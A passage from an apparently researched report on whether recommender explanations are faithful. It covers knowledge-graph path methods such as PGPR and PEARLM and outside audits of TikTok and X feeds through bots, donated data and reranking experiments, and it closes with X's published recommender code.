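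Two reports also contain figures that differ from the paper's own results. For the ordinary network in the gender sample, the report gives a gap of 0.0300, while the results give 0.0078. The reports therefore make the ordinary network look less fair than FairVGNN, which had a gap of 0.0115, when it was slightly fairer in the results. The difference between the two networks may be due to chance, since the team ran each model only three times and found no statistically significant differences, though the test they used could not have found any with so few runs.

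Ahire and colleagues present the reports as a qualitative demonstration and did not test whether they help anyone understand the system. The reports show only that a language model can turn four numbers into confident prose. To explain a recommendation, the model would also need the subgraph and the results of removing links from it. Ordinary code could work out whether bias rose or fell, so the language model would only have to put the result into words.

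## Whether paths through a knowledge graph explain a recommendation

Most links in the graphs described so far record clicks. A knowledge graph adds links for facts, such as who directed a film, and names each kind of link. If a recommender reaches a film by following named links from the user, that path might itself explain the recommendation, so nobody would need to search for an explanation afterwards.

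Pla Karidi and Pitoura (2024), in *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders*, give an example that looks like this with the links named:

user → watched → *Ulysses' Gaze* → directed by → Theo Angelopoulos → directed → *The Beekeeper*

A template can turn the path into a sentence: "We recommend *The Beekeeper* because you watched *Ulysses' Gaze*, also directed by Theo Angelopoulos."

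The best-known system of this kind is Policy-Guided Path Reasoning (PGPR), which Xian, Fu and colleagues built for Amazon products and described in *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (2019). They objected to recommenders that choose an item first and look for a connecting path later, because such a path has no part in the choice. PGPR finds the path and the item together, so they consider the path a "genuine explanation". Researchers still hope that paths can explain recommendations in this way. The survey *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) calls the "structured and causal character" of such paths their main strength.

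### How PGPR finds a path

PGPR uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that moves through the graph one link at a time. Before that, it learns an embedding of 100 numbers for every user, item, brand, category and review word, and for every kind of link. The score of an item for a user is:

score = (user + "purchase" link) · item + the item's own learned constant

Suppose a film service uses the same method with two numbers per embedding. The user is (0.5, 0.3), the "watched" link is (0.2, 0.1) and *The Beekeeper* is (0.8, 0.1), with a constant of zero. The user and link embeddings add up to (0.7, 0.4), so the film's score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.60.

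The search then works as follows:

1. *State.* The policy receives the embeddings of the user, the current node, the previous node and the link just followed, 400 numbers in all.
2. *Allowed links.* It may follow any link from the current node, in either direction, unless the link leads back to a node already on the path. It may also stay where it is.
3. *Pruning.* Some nodes have thousands of links, so PGPR scores them for this user with the embeddings and keeps at most 250.
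4. *Choice.* A neural network gives each remaining link a probability.
5. *Reward.* The path ends after three steps. If it ends at an item, the reward is the item's score divided by the highest score of any item for that user, with negative results set to zero. If it ends anywhere else, the reward is zero.

If the user's highest-scoring film scores 0.75 and *The Beekeeper* scores 0.60, a path that ends at *The Beekeeper* gets a reward of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Training raises the probability of choosing links that lead to high rewards.

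To make recommendations, PGPR uses *beam search*, which follows only the most probable options at each step. In most of the tests, it kept the 25 best first links, the 5 best continuations of each and the best last link for each of those, which gives 25 × 5 × 1 = 125 paths. It discards paths that don't end at an item. When several paths reach the same item, it shows the most probable one. It then ranks the items by reward.

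Xian and colleagues tested PGPR on four Amazon datasets, training on 70 per cent of purchases and holding back the rest. The table shows the percentage of users for whom at least one of ten recommendations was a held-back purchase. JRL, the strongest earlier model in their comparison, combines ratings, text and images.

| Products | JRL | PGPR |
|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Clothing | 4.6 | 7.0 |
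| Cell phones | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Beauty | 12.8 | 14.4 |

PGPR beat the baselines on all four datasets, though barely on CDs. But Xian and colleagues mention that recommending items directly from this type of embedding, without any paths, did slightly better than PGPR.

### What the path leaves unexplained

The reward depends only on the user and the final item. *The Beekeeper* gets a reward of 0.80 whether the search reaches it through its director, its genre or another viewer. Since PGPR ranks items by reward, and the highest score is the same for all of one user's items, the final order is the order of the embedding scores. The director link can help *The Beekeeper* get onto the list but doesn't affect its position there.

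In the terms used for X's feed, the path explains retrieval but not ranking. "Because you watched *Ulysses' Gaze*, also directed by Theo Angelopoulos" accurately describes how the search found the film. It doesn't explain why the film ranked above another, which depends on two dot products whose numbers have no readable meaning.

The path is an incomplete account even of retrieval. It shows that the search went from *Ulysses' Gaze* to the director, but not why it followed that link rather than one to the film's genre or cast. That choice came from the pruning scores and the policy network, which both depend on learned embeddings. Pruning evidently affects the recommendations, because PGPR was generally more accurate when it kept fewer links.

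The recommendations also depend on how many branches the search keeps at each step. On the beauty data, Xian and colleagues changed these numbers from 25, 5 and 1 to 10, 12 and 1. This reduced the number of paths from 125 to 120 but raised the accuracy measure NDCG from 5.4 to 5.9 per cent. Some products therefore appeared or disappeared because of a search setting that isn't shown in any path.

*Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024) describes PGPR's reward as also depending on a list of permitted path patterns, such as user → item → brand → item. Writing this list takes expert knowledge and becomes impractical for long paths. Its successor, UPGPR, changes the reward but keeps the embeddings, states and actions, so the reasons for choosing each link remain just as hard to interpret.

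### Several paths to one item

PGPR found between 1.4 and 2.0 paths per recommended item on average. Suppose it reaches *The Beekeeper* through the director with probability 0.06 and through the genre "drama" with probability 0.02, and shows the more probable path as the explanation. If an engineer deletes the link between the film and its director, Angelopoulos, but leaves the embeddings alone, the search can still reach the film through "drama", and the film keeps the same reward and place in the list. The pasta-and-bread example has the same problem, with videos in a history instead of paths through a graph.

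Xian and colleagues proposed showing users more than one path, but they didn't test what happens when a path is removed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, ran such tests on a recommender that takes in many paths at once and gives each an attention weight. As an alternative to these weights, they altered a path slightly and measured how far the recommendation score fell.

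They repeated the training ten times and followed the weights of 100 paths. Only 16 per cent of the attention weights stayed roughly the same, compared with all of the weights from their own method. A retrained model may actually rely on different paths, so attention weights that change are not necessarily wrong. In a more direct test, they gave the recommender only the chosen paths and measured how close its score came to the original. For car products, the squared error was 0.656 with paths chosen by attention, 0.630 with random paths and about 0.001 with paths chosen by their method. For films, the error was 0.045 with attention and 0.492 with random paths, so attention can sometimes help choose paths.

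Some of the team's other evidence is about whether the explanations seem plausible. For one buyer of musical equipment, their method gave the lowest weight to a path through the category "Musical Instrument". They counted this as a success because such a broad category explains little to the buyer, but the category may still have influenced the model.

Other systems replace or remove dull paths. *PAGSL* (2026), which recommends scholars to one another, removes nodes with very many links so that its explanations pass through "Internet of Things" or "Automation" instead of "Statistics". *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* (2022) reorders products and paths to favour recent purchases, popular entities and variety. These changes may help readers, but if the model relied on a path through "Statistics", an explanation that omits that path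 is less faithful to the model.

Summaries can cause the same problem. Pla Karidi and Pitoura merge the paths for several recommendations into one small graph. In their example, the recommender reached *Eternity and a Day* through *Landscape in the Mist*, another user, *The Travelling Players* and the genre "drama". The summary reduces three paths with 13 links to a graph with six. That graph connects the user to *Eternity and a Day* through *Ulysses' Gaze*, Angelopoulos and "drama", a route that is easier to follow but that the recommender did not take.

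### Replicating the path methods

Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact*, tried to rerun seven recommenders that produce paths. Three had no public code, and a fourth depended on a defunct online resource. The remaining three were PGPR, CAFE and UCPR. CAFE builds a rough profile of a user's habits and then searches for paths that fit it, while UCPR also tracks the user's apparent needs.

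The team tested all three on films from MovieLens and music from Last.fm, against three knowledge-graph recommenders that don't give paths. On films, the two groups were about equally accurate, with NDCG of 0.26 to 0.28 for the path methods and 0.26 to 0.29 for the others. On music, the best path method scored 0.34 and the best of the others 0.40. The team found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the groups, but a test with only three methods in each could easily miss one. The path methods recommended a narrower part of the catalogue. The best of them covered 42 per cent of the films, and the best of the others covered 75 per cent.

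The paths also ran out as the lists grew longer:

| Recommended items that came with a path | List of 10 | List of 20 | List of 50 | List of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGPR, films | 100% | 99% | 99% | 78% |
| PGPR, music | 98% | 74% | 31% | 15% |
| UCPR, films | 61% | 34% | 14% | 7% |
| UCPR, music | 99% | 98% | 68% | 35% |
| CAFE, both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CAFE managed this because engineers set the list length before training and CAFE widens its search to match, which makes it somewhat less accurate. The study calls this percentage "fidelity", but it measures only whether an explanation exists, so a system could score 100 per cent with paths that had nothing to do with its choices.

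Existing paths can also be repetitive. PGPR's film explanations used few kinds of path, while CAFE's repeatedly cited a small number of films from the user's history. Someone who sees the same film in ten explanations may conclude that the rest of their history doesn't affect their recommendations.

In *Path-Level Explainability in Knowledge Graph Recommenders*, Liu compared the wording of paths with users' reviews. Paths from PGPR and TPRec, a related model that takes time into account, matched the reviews better than those from the other systems. Of all the measures of explanation quality, this match also differed most between correct and incorrect recommendations. A match suggests that the path names something the user cares about, but it doesn't establish what caused the recommendation. Liu also warns that not every path reflects the model's decision.

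### Paths with invented links

PGPR can follow only links that exist in the knowledge graph. A newer approach treats a path as a sentence whose words are nodes and links, and trains a language model to write it one word at a time. The last word is the recommended item. With ordinary text generation, the model can invent links, such as one saying that Johnny Depp starred in *Interstellar*, although he isn't in the film.

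*Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023) measured how often PLM, an early system of this type, produces links that exist in the knowledge graph. The researchers rebuilt PLM because its code had not been released. In three-step paths, the first link was in the graph for 58 per cent of film paths and 65 per cent of music paths. All three links were in the graph for only 6 per cent of film paths and 10 per cent of music paths.

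The remedy is *constrained decoding*. Before the model chooses each word, the software looks up which nodes or links can come next in the graph and sets the probability of everything else to zero. After "Theo Angelopoulos, directed", only films by Angelopoulos remain possible. The team built this into a new model, PEARLM, and added it to PLM.

| Model | Fully real film paths | NDCG on films | Fully real music paths | NDCG on music |
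|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM | 6% | 0.27 | 10% | 0.28 |
| PLM, constrained | 100% | 0.27 | 100% | 0.28 |
| PEARLM, unconstrained | 11% | 0.45 | 14% | 0.60 |
| PEARLM | 100% | 0.44 | 100% | 0.59 |

Preventing invented links barely reduced accuracy, which helps anyone who wants true explanations but also raises doubt about whether the links matter. PLM recommended equally well when 94 per cent of its film paths contained a false link and when none did, so its accuracy can't have depended much on following real facts. The model may choose films largely from what it learned about the user and fill in the middle of the path on the way to them. The averages don't settle this, because the two versions may have recommended different films.

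A direct test would be to replace the director halfway through a path and record whether the recommended film changes. In a constrained model, the film often has to change because the next film must be by the new director. The link then affects which films the model can recommend, though the model's preference among that director's films may still depend on other factors.

The paper's title calls such paths "faithful", meaning faithful to the graph, but a path can be entirely true and still not be the reason for a recommendation. PEARLM's large lead in accuracy also calls for some caution, because PGPR scored 0.18 on music in the team's comparison but 0.31 in their earlier replication study, on data with the same numbers of users and items, split in the same way.

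### Language models that describe paths

Many recent systems keep the knowledge graph and use a general-purpose language model to write the explanation. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that graphs will give these models facts about users and items that they would otherwise lack. Whether the model's text explains the recommendation depends on the stage at which the system uses the path.

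*X-KGRank* ranks films using LightGCN alone and looks for knowledge-graph paths only afterwards. It searches for a path to each film in the less popular half of the catalogue, but not to the more popular films. If it finds no direct path, it tries a shared genre, then films with overlapping audiences, and finally inserts a placeholder link so that the language model has a connection to use.

Such a path may explain little about a recommendation. In one demonstration, a text search for a mind-bending thriller returned *What Lies Beneath*, which fits, and *Twister*, a film about tornadoes that has the tag "thriller". The system retrieved the same path for both films, through *Girl, Interrupted* and another user who had rated it, so the path can't explain why either film appeared. The language model Flan-T5 then described *Twister* as a mind-bending thriller with unexpected twists.

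*MMP-Refer* (2026) also starts from an item already chosen. It retrieves paths between the user and the item and asks the language model to "explain why the user would enjoy this item". The answer may help someone decide what to watch, but it doesn't explain why the system recommended the item.

A path is more likely to be a cause of the recommendation when the ranking model receives it as input. *LlamaRec-LKG-RAG* (2025) describes an experiment that added paths to the prompt of a language model that ranks items. An engineer could delete the director path from the prompt and rerun the model to see whether *The Beekeeper* drops in the ranking. The paper leaves explanations to future work, and notes that finding all the paths is slow and that longer prompts increase the computation needed for each ranking.

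### What users make of paths

Before building PEARLM, Balloccu and colleagues showed film recommendations to 164 people. Each person received an invented viewing history and rated several explanations from 1 to 3. Half had a warning that some explanations might contain errors. The people without a warning gave these average ratings:

| Explanation | Transparency | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Because you watched" a film | 1.66 | 1.67 |
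| A similar user watched the film | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Accurate path | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| Path with invented facts | 2.00 | 1.51 |

People trusted the false paths least, but rated them as more transparent than the plain "because you watched" explanation. The comparison between accurate and false paths is not quite fair, because the researchers wrote the accurate ones by hand and PLM generated the false ones.

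The study also asked people to report errors. Without a warning, 33.3 per cent correctly identified errors in the false paths and 10.7 per cent reported errors in accurate ones. With a warning, the first figure fell to 13.3 per cent and the second rose to 22.0 per cent. The warning made people more suspicious but no better at spotting errors. It is harder still to find out whether a true fact about a film influenced the ranking, because users cannot check this from the path alone.

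*Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) compared graph drawings with written explanations and charts of feature importance, measuring understanding separately from preference. People said they preferred the graphs and found them more usable than the charts, but they understood the recommendations better with the written explanations. The graphs in the preliminary interviews linked readers to books they had rated, and several of the 12 people interviewed asked for genres and authors, which a knowledge graph would supply.

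Those interviews also suggest why people may accept a path without examining it. Participants judged a recommended book mainly by whether they recognised its author or liked its genre, and considered the links to other readers later, if at all. One participant called a book relevant because it was by a favourite author, but saw no connection between the book and the graph that was supposed to explain the recommendation.

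## Testing a recommender from outside

Someone who sees a reason or a path beside a recommendation can't check it without access to the model. Most researchers, journalists and regulators also lack that access, but they can change what a recommender receives and record what it shows. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on TikTok's advertising, auditors who work this way usually start with a question and turn it into scenarios for bots or people to act out.

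| Method | What researchers do | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | Run automated accounts that differ in one action | How does the feed respond to that action? | Bots don't behave like people |
| Donated data | Collect feeds or viewing histories from volunteers | What does the system show real people? | Volunteers may be unusual, and a history doesn't include the feed they would otherwise have had |
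| Scraping | Download public posts, links and counts | What is on the platform, and how do people respond to it? | The data seldom record who saw what |
| Field experiments | Randomly change volunteers' real feeds | How does the change affect people? | The platform may never make that change itself |

Sock puppets and field experiments can answer causal questions by themselves. Donated and scraped data need an added comparison.

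### Bots that differ in one action

In the simplest sock-puppet test, two new accounts do the same things except that one of them also likes cooking videos. Even accounts that behave identically get different feeds, so a difference between the two feeds may not be due to the likes. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of bots through up to four sessions of 250 videos each. Two bots that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of only 10 per cent. Without that baseline, a researcher who found 10 per cent similarity between a bot that liked videos and one that didn't could easily have attributed the difference to the likes.

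In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's recommender by *cloning* accounts. They recorded the network traffic between TikTok's phone app and its servers, then replayed an account's viewing history into new accounts. TikTok's feed treated the copies alike, so the team could make each copy behave differently from then on.

Their experiment had three phases of 200 videos each:

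1. An account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through its feed, watching videos on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. Some copies of this account skipped everything. Others watched videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested".
3. Half the copies went back to watching the topic, and the other half carried on as before.

The team ran this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced the number of videos on the topic, and the button usually worked better. The test may understate the button's effect, because the accounts that pressed it watched each video first, and watching is a sign of interest. Many users may never find the button, which appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

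When accounts started watching the topic again, it often took over their feeds, more so for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. But they compared these accounts with ones that kept rejecting the topic, and no account in the third phase started watching it for the first time. TikTok may have kept a record of the old interest, or it may respond just as quickly to anyone who watches a few cooking videos.

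### How bots mislead

Bots rarely use an app the way people do. Most of Mosnar and colleagues' bots watched nearly every video to the end, up to a two-minute limit, whereas an earlier study of real TikTok histories found that people leave most videos unfinished. A feed that adapts to viewing time may therefore treat such a bot as a user who likes nearly every video.

The platform may also fail to record a bot's actions. Mosnar and colleagues requested their bots' data from TikTok under European data protection law. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. The team found that watching affects the feed more than liking does, but this may be partly because some likes never reached the recommender. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the phone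 app, which takes much more work.

TikTok banned five of the team's bots during the audit and 15 more afterwards. Researchers also often use a proxy server to make a bot appear to be in another country, but some of the team's proxies were not where the provider said they were. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, instead ran its bots on computers in Kyrgyzstan. It used each bot only once so that one test could not affect the next.

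### What volunteers' feeds reveal

Donated data come from people with real histories and habits. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) added a chronological feed for comparison, which such data had lacked. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same moment, the team fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order.

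The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17). Participants valued the political tweets it selected less than the chronological ones, so it was not simply showing them the political tweets they said they wanted.

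Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person valued most. It contained less anger and less hostility overall than the algorithm's feed, but about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents. Most of the reduction came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. The team had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, but a platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts by opponents.

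The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. An algorithmic feed can add posts from strangers as well as reorder posts from followed accounts, so the extra anger may have come from retrieval, the model's predictions or the weights. The algorithm can also influence the chronological feed by affecting whom people follow.

Gauthier and colleagues made a similar comparison during their 2023 experiment on X, using the first 100 posts in each type of feed. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 per cent. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 784 ran the extension, although the team offered extra pay. In AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), the researcher Clément Henin warns that such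 extensions attract people who are keen on auditing. Henin prefers histories that users download from the platform, but those don't include a second feed for comparison.

### What scraping leaves out

Scraped data cover far more posts and don't depend on volunteers, but they usually don't include what each user saw in their feed. A post with 200 likes may have been shown to 2,000 people, of whom 10 per cent liked it, or to 10,000 people, of whom 2 per cent did. In the second case, its likes are due more to how widely the recommender showed it.

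Platforms sometimes publish recommendations through an API, an interface that lets other software request data. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that audits of YouTube multiplied mainly because its API offered the data they needed, though it no longer does. Even a complete record of recommendations would not separate the algorithm's effect from users' own preferences.

### Reordering real feeds

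A browser extension can also change a feed before the user sees it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, describes how such an extension intercepts incoming posts, reorders them and inserts extra material such as survey questions. Researchers can then test, without the platform's help, how a different feed affects people.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X before the 2024 US election. They used a language model to identify political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week and left the others' alone.

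| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to such posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the posts affected how people felt about the other party, though the wide intervals leave the size of the effect uncertain. Anger also fell or rose by about five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. Three-quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X, so probably few adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

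The experiment tested the effect of a type of post, not of X's own algorithm. To increase a participant's exposure to these posts, Piccardi and colleagues inserted some from other participants' feeds, which X might never have shown to that participant. Gauthier and colleagues switched people between X's two feeds, which may have changed the number of hostile posts much less. This helps to explain why they found no detectable change in hostility between parties.

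Neither experiment shows what would happen if X changed everyone's feed. Authors whose hostile posts stopped reaching people might write fewer of them, and the effect could then be larger than in a test on a thousand volunteers.

### Which items a user can reach

These tests record what users see, or how a different feed affects them. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) examines what users could see if they behaved differently. An item is *reachable* for a user if some permitted change to the user's ratings would get it recommended. A user's *recourse* is the percentage of unseen items that the user can reach. The system's *availability* is the percentage of items that at least one user can reach.

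These questions have exact answers for models that score items by a dot product. In this example, the app scores four videos: the pasta video and match highlights from the earlier examples, a news clip, and a video about stadium food. It shows only the one with the highest score.

| Video | Embedding | Cooking fan (0.9, 0.2) | Fan of both (0.7, 0.7) | Dislikes both (−0.8, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
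| Pasta | (0.8, 0.1) | **0.74** | 0.63 | −0.72 |
| Highlights | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.27 | **0.70** | −0.80 |
| News clip | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.11 | −0.14 | **0.16** |
| Stadium food | (0.34, 0.38) | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.58 |

The stadium-food video never ranks first, even for someone who loves both cooking and football. Its embedding is 40 per cent pasta video, 40 per cent highlights and 20 per cent news clip, so its score for any user is the same weighted average of those three videos' scores and can't be higher than the highest of them.

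Dean and colleagues generalize this using the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the item embeddings. If a system shows one item at a time, only items at the corners of the hull are available. The stadium-food video lies inside the hull, but it becomes available if the app shows two videos, because it ranks second for the cooking fan. Adding a third number to each embedding could also move it to a corner.

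For longer lists, the team used a quicker check, testing whether each of 10,681 films in MovieLens would make the list for an imaginary user whose embedding equals the film's own. With 16 numbers per embedding, and allowing for users who had seen up to about 100 films, roughly 60 per cent passed. With 256 or more numbers, about 99 per cent did. These figures are minimums, since a film that fails may still make another user's list. Less popular films failed more often, and if the system never recommends them, they are less likely to get the ratings that could change this.

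A particular user may still be unable to get an available film recommended to them. Each rating that a user can change moves their embedding in one direction, so they need at least 16 sufficiently different ratings to fully control an embedding of 16 numbers, and at least 256 for one of 256 numbers. Larger models therefore gave less control to people with short rating histories, even though they made more films available. When users could influence the system only by rating five new films, rating five random films gave them slightly more recourse than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings.

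The hull calculation requires the item embeddings, which outsiders rarely have, but they can try different user histories instead. Finding a history that brings up an item proves that the item is reachable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is unreachable. Part of the result extends to two-tower retrieval like X's, which also ends in a dot product. A post inside the hull can never come first, but a post at a corner may also be unreachable if the user tower never produces an embedding that ranks it first.

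### Control over several rounds

Dean and colleagues consider a single round of changes, but on a real platform each response affects what appears next. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, define an audit by what the auditor changes, which outcome they record and how they turn the outcome into a number. They use this to define three measures:

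- *Future reachability* is the highest probability of getting a chosen item after a given number of further rounds, if the user can rate whatever appears in any way they like.
- *Past reachability* is the highest probability of getting it now if the user had rated recent items differently. The items stay the same, and the auditor retrains the recommender on the edited ratings.
- *Stability* is high if another user can do little to change this user's recommendations by changing their own ratings, either past or future.

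Suppose a user's feed contains only cat videos. If lower ratings for past cat videos would have produced a more varied feed, past reachability is high, and the narrow feed partly reflects the user's own choices. If the user starts to favour dog videos but the feed stays full of cat videos, future reachability is low.

An auditor with full access can calculate these measures with gradients, repeatedly changing the ratings in the direction that raises the item's probability. Sharma and colleagues prove that for matrix factorization with fixed item embeddings, this search can't get stuck at a lower peak when calculating past reachability. For past stability, with user embeddings fixed, the most damaging ratings are at the limits of the scale. With five ratings to edit, an auditor can try all 2^5 = 32 combinations of the lowest and highest ratings.

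An auditor who can only query the system can estimate the gradient by changing ratings slightly. Suppose rating one dog video 2.9 gives another a 0.208 probability of being recommended, and rating it 3.1 gives 0.212. The slope is 0.004 / 0.2 = 0.02 per rating point, so the auditor tries a higher rating. When there are many ratings, the auditor changes them all slightly in a random direction and compares the results. In the team's tests, this method found smaller gains in reachability than exact gradients did, but matched them on stability.

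Even the query method requires more access than an outsider usually has. A live feed returns items, not probabilities, and users can't give a video a rating such as 3.1 stars. An auditor would need roughly 80,000 independent requests for each rating to distinguish a probability of 0.208 from one of 0.212 by counting recommendations.

The team applied the measures to about a million MovieLens ratings. Five rounds of changes gave users more control over their recommendations than one round did, but also gave other people more influence over those recommendations. Matrix factorization had higher reachability but lower stability than a recurrent neural network. With matrix factorization, most users could change another person's recommendations either almost completely or barely at all.

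The team measured lower reachability with more randomness, but wrote the opposite in the paper's conclusion. The system picked items with probability proportional to e^(β × score), so a higher β makes the choice less random. If new ratings raise an item's score by 0.5, its odds against items with unchanged scores grow about 1.5 times when β is 0.8 and about 12 times when β is 5. Consistent with this, changing the ratings raised most items' probabilities only slightly when β was 0.8, but raised some about a thousandfold when β was 5. Recommendations also became more stable as β rose.

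### Agents that try to steer

An auditor can use software to search for the best possible ratings instead of calculating them. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CtrlBench-Rec, in which agents run by a language model try to steer a recommender by clicking. The agents have three tasks: to find items from a target set, to get recommendations that reflect a chosen mix of interests, and to get away from popular items. The system starts with 100 agents, groups those that behave alike and merges each group's experience into one agent, which leaves 26.

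The table gives the percentage of target films found after 20 rounds with five recommenders trained on or applied to MovieLens.

| Recommender | 26 random agents | 26 merged agents | 100 random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 2.9 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| SASRec | 6.6 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| TwHIN-BERT | 7.2 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| BGE | 23.4 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.1 | 13.9 | 20.1 |

The merged agents always beat the same number of agents clicking at random, so their choices helped. But 100 random agents found more than the merged agents in every case, contrary to the paper's claim that the 26 merged agents outperform the original 100. A low score therefore depends on how many agents took part as well as on how well the recommender responds.

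Some goals were much harder than others. After 20 rounds, the agents had found 19.6 per cent of war films but only three of the 44 film-noir titles. Agents with a strong existing taste could shift their recommendations to a different taste, though the decisive change came only around the ninth round. Merged agents were little better than random ones at getting away from popular items.

With 200 rounds, the share of target items found levelled off at about 55 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the recommender can't reliably retrieve the rest. That may be true, or the agents may have failed to find strategies that would work. Only a calculation like Dean and colleagues' could show which explanation is right. All the tests used public datasets, so they don't measure how well any live platform responds to its users.

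### Identifying a recommender from behaviour alone

Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, try to work out which recommender a platform uses without seeing any recommendations. For each recommender on a list of candidates, they train a model of user behaviour as if that recommender had chosen what people saw. They then choose the candidate whose model gives the recorded behaviour the highest probability. For example, if one candidate's model gives each of three recorded choices a probability of 0.5, their joint probability is 0.125. If another's gives each choice 0.2, the joint probability is 0.008, so the first candidate fits better.

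The team had no platform data with a known recommender, so they generated some from a network of academics who write papers together. The candidate recommenders included one that recommended the most popular papers, one that recommended popular papers on an author's topics, and LightGCN. The candidate that had generated the data usually fitted it best. The exception was a candidate that used information about authors' future collaborations, which no live recommender could have.

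This is still far from identifying TikTok's or X's recommender. Guidotti and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and for some candidates they used the real numbers of co-authors to improve the artificial data. The method can only choose from the list of candidates it is given. A platform's actual mixture of retrieval, predictions, weights and filters is unlikely to be on that list, so even the best match could be a poor description. Several candidates may also fit the observed behaviour equally well, as with the log of jazz listening.

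### Unknown causes and short-lived results

Suppose a careful experiment with cloned accounts shows that clicking "Not Interested" halves the number of cooking videos recommended. The experimenter still can't tell which stage of the pipeline caused the drop, though published code can sometimes narrow the possibilities. If the videos return a month later, the user can't tell whether the click no longer influences the model or a rule has expired.

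An effect found by outside testers may disappear when the company retrains the model. In July 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that TikTok led bots into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including one bot that received a stream of depressing content within half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect, according to AlgorithmWatch. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone.

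Mosnar and colleagues saw larger differences when they reran earlier TikTok audits more than three years later. Following an account had affected the feed most in the earlier studies, but watching videos had the strongest effect in the new tests. The similarity between the feeds of identical bots had fallen from 35 to 10 per cent.

Part of the difference may come from the method. The team had to replace outdated topics and rewrite software that no longer worked on TikTok's website. It also corrected a setting that made bots watch the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. The results also depended on how the team measured similarity. By the proportion of shared hashtags, most feeds of bots in different countries were about a tenth as similar as those of bots in the same country. When a single partly matching hashtag counted as a match, similarity fell only from 80–90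 per cent to about 65 per cent.

The rerun took about nine months of work. One earlier study had published only part of its code, and the link to another study's code no longer worked. Without the videos that the original bots were shown, the team could not tell whether TikTok had changed its algorithm or people had started posting different things.

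## What X's published source code reveals

Tests from outside can show that a feed favours angry posts, but they seldom show which part of the system causes it. Source code could show this if a company published enough of it. X is the main test case, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, describe it as the first very large platform to release recommender code in such detail. They also cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, in which only one audit, of news apps, had inspected source code directly.

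### Two repositories

X has published its code in two repositories. The old one, "the-algorithm", began under Twitter. The new one, "x-algorithm", contains a rewritten system, so a finding about one repository may not hold for the other.

| Date | Repository | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Old | Pipeline code, without trained models or data |
| September 2025 | Old | A rebuilt "For You" pipeline that can use labels from Grok, xAI's language model |
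| January 2026 | New | The rewritten system, with example code for its ranking model |
| May 2026 | New | A version that outsiders can run, with a small trained model |
| August 2026 | New | Ranking weights in use, filtering code and training code |

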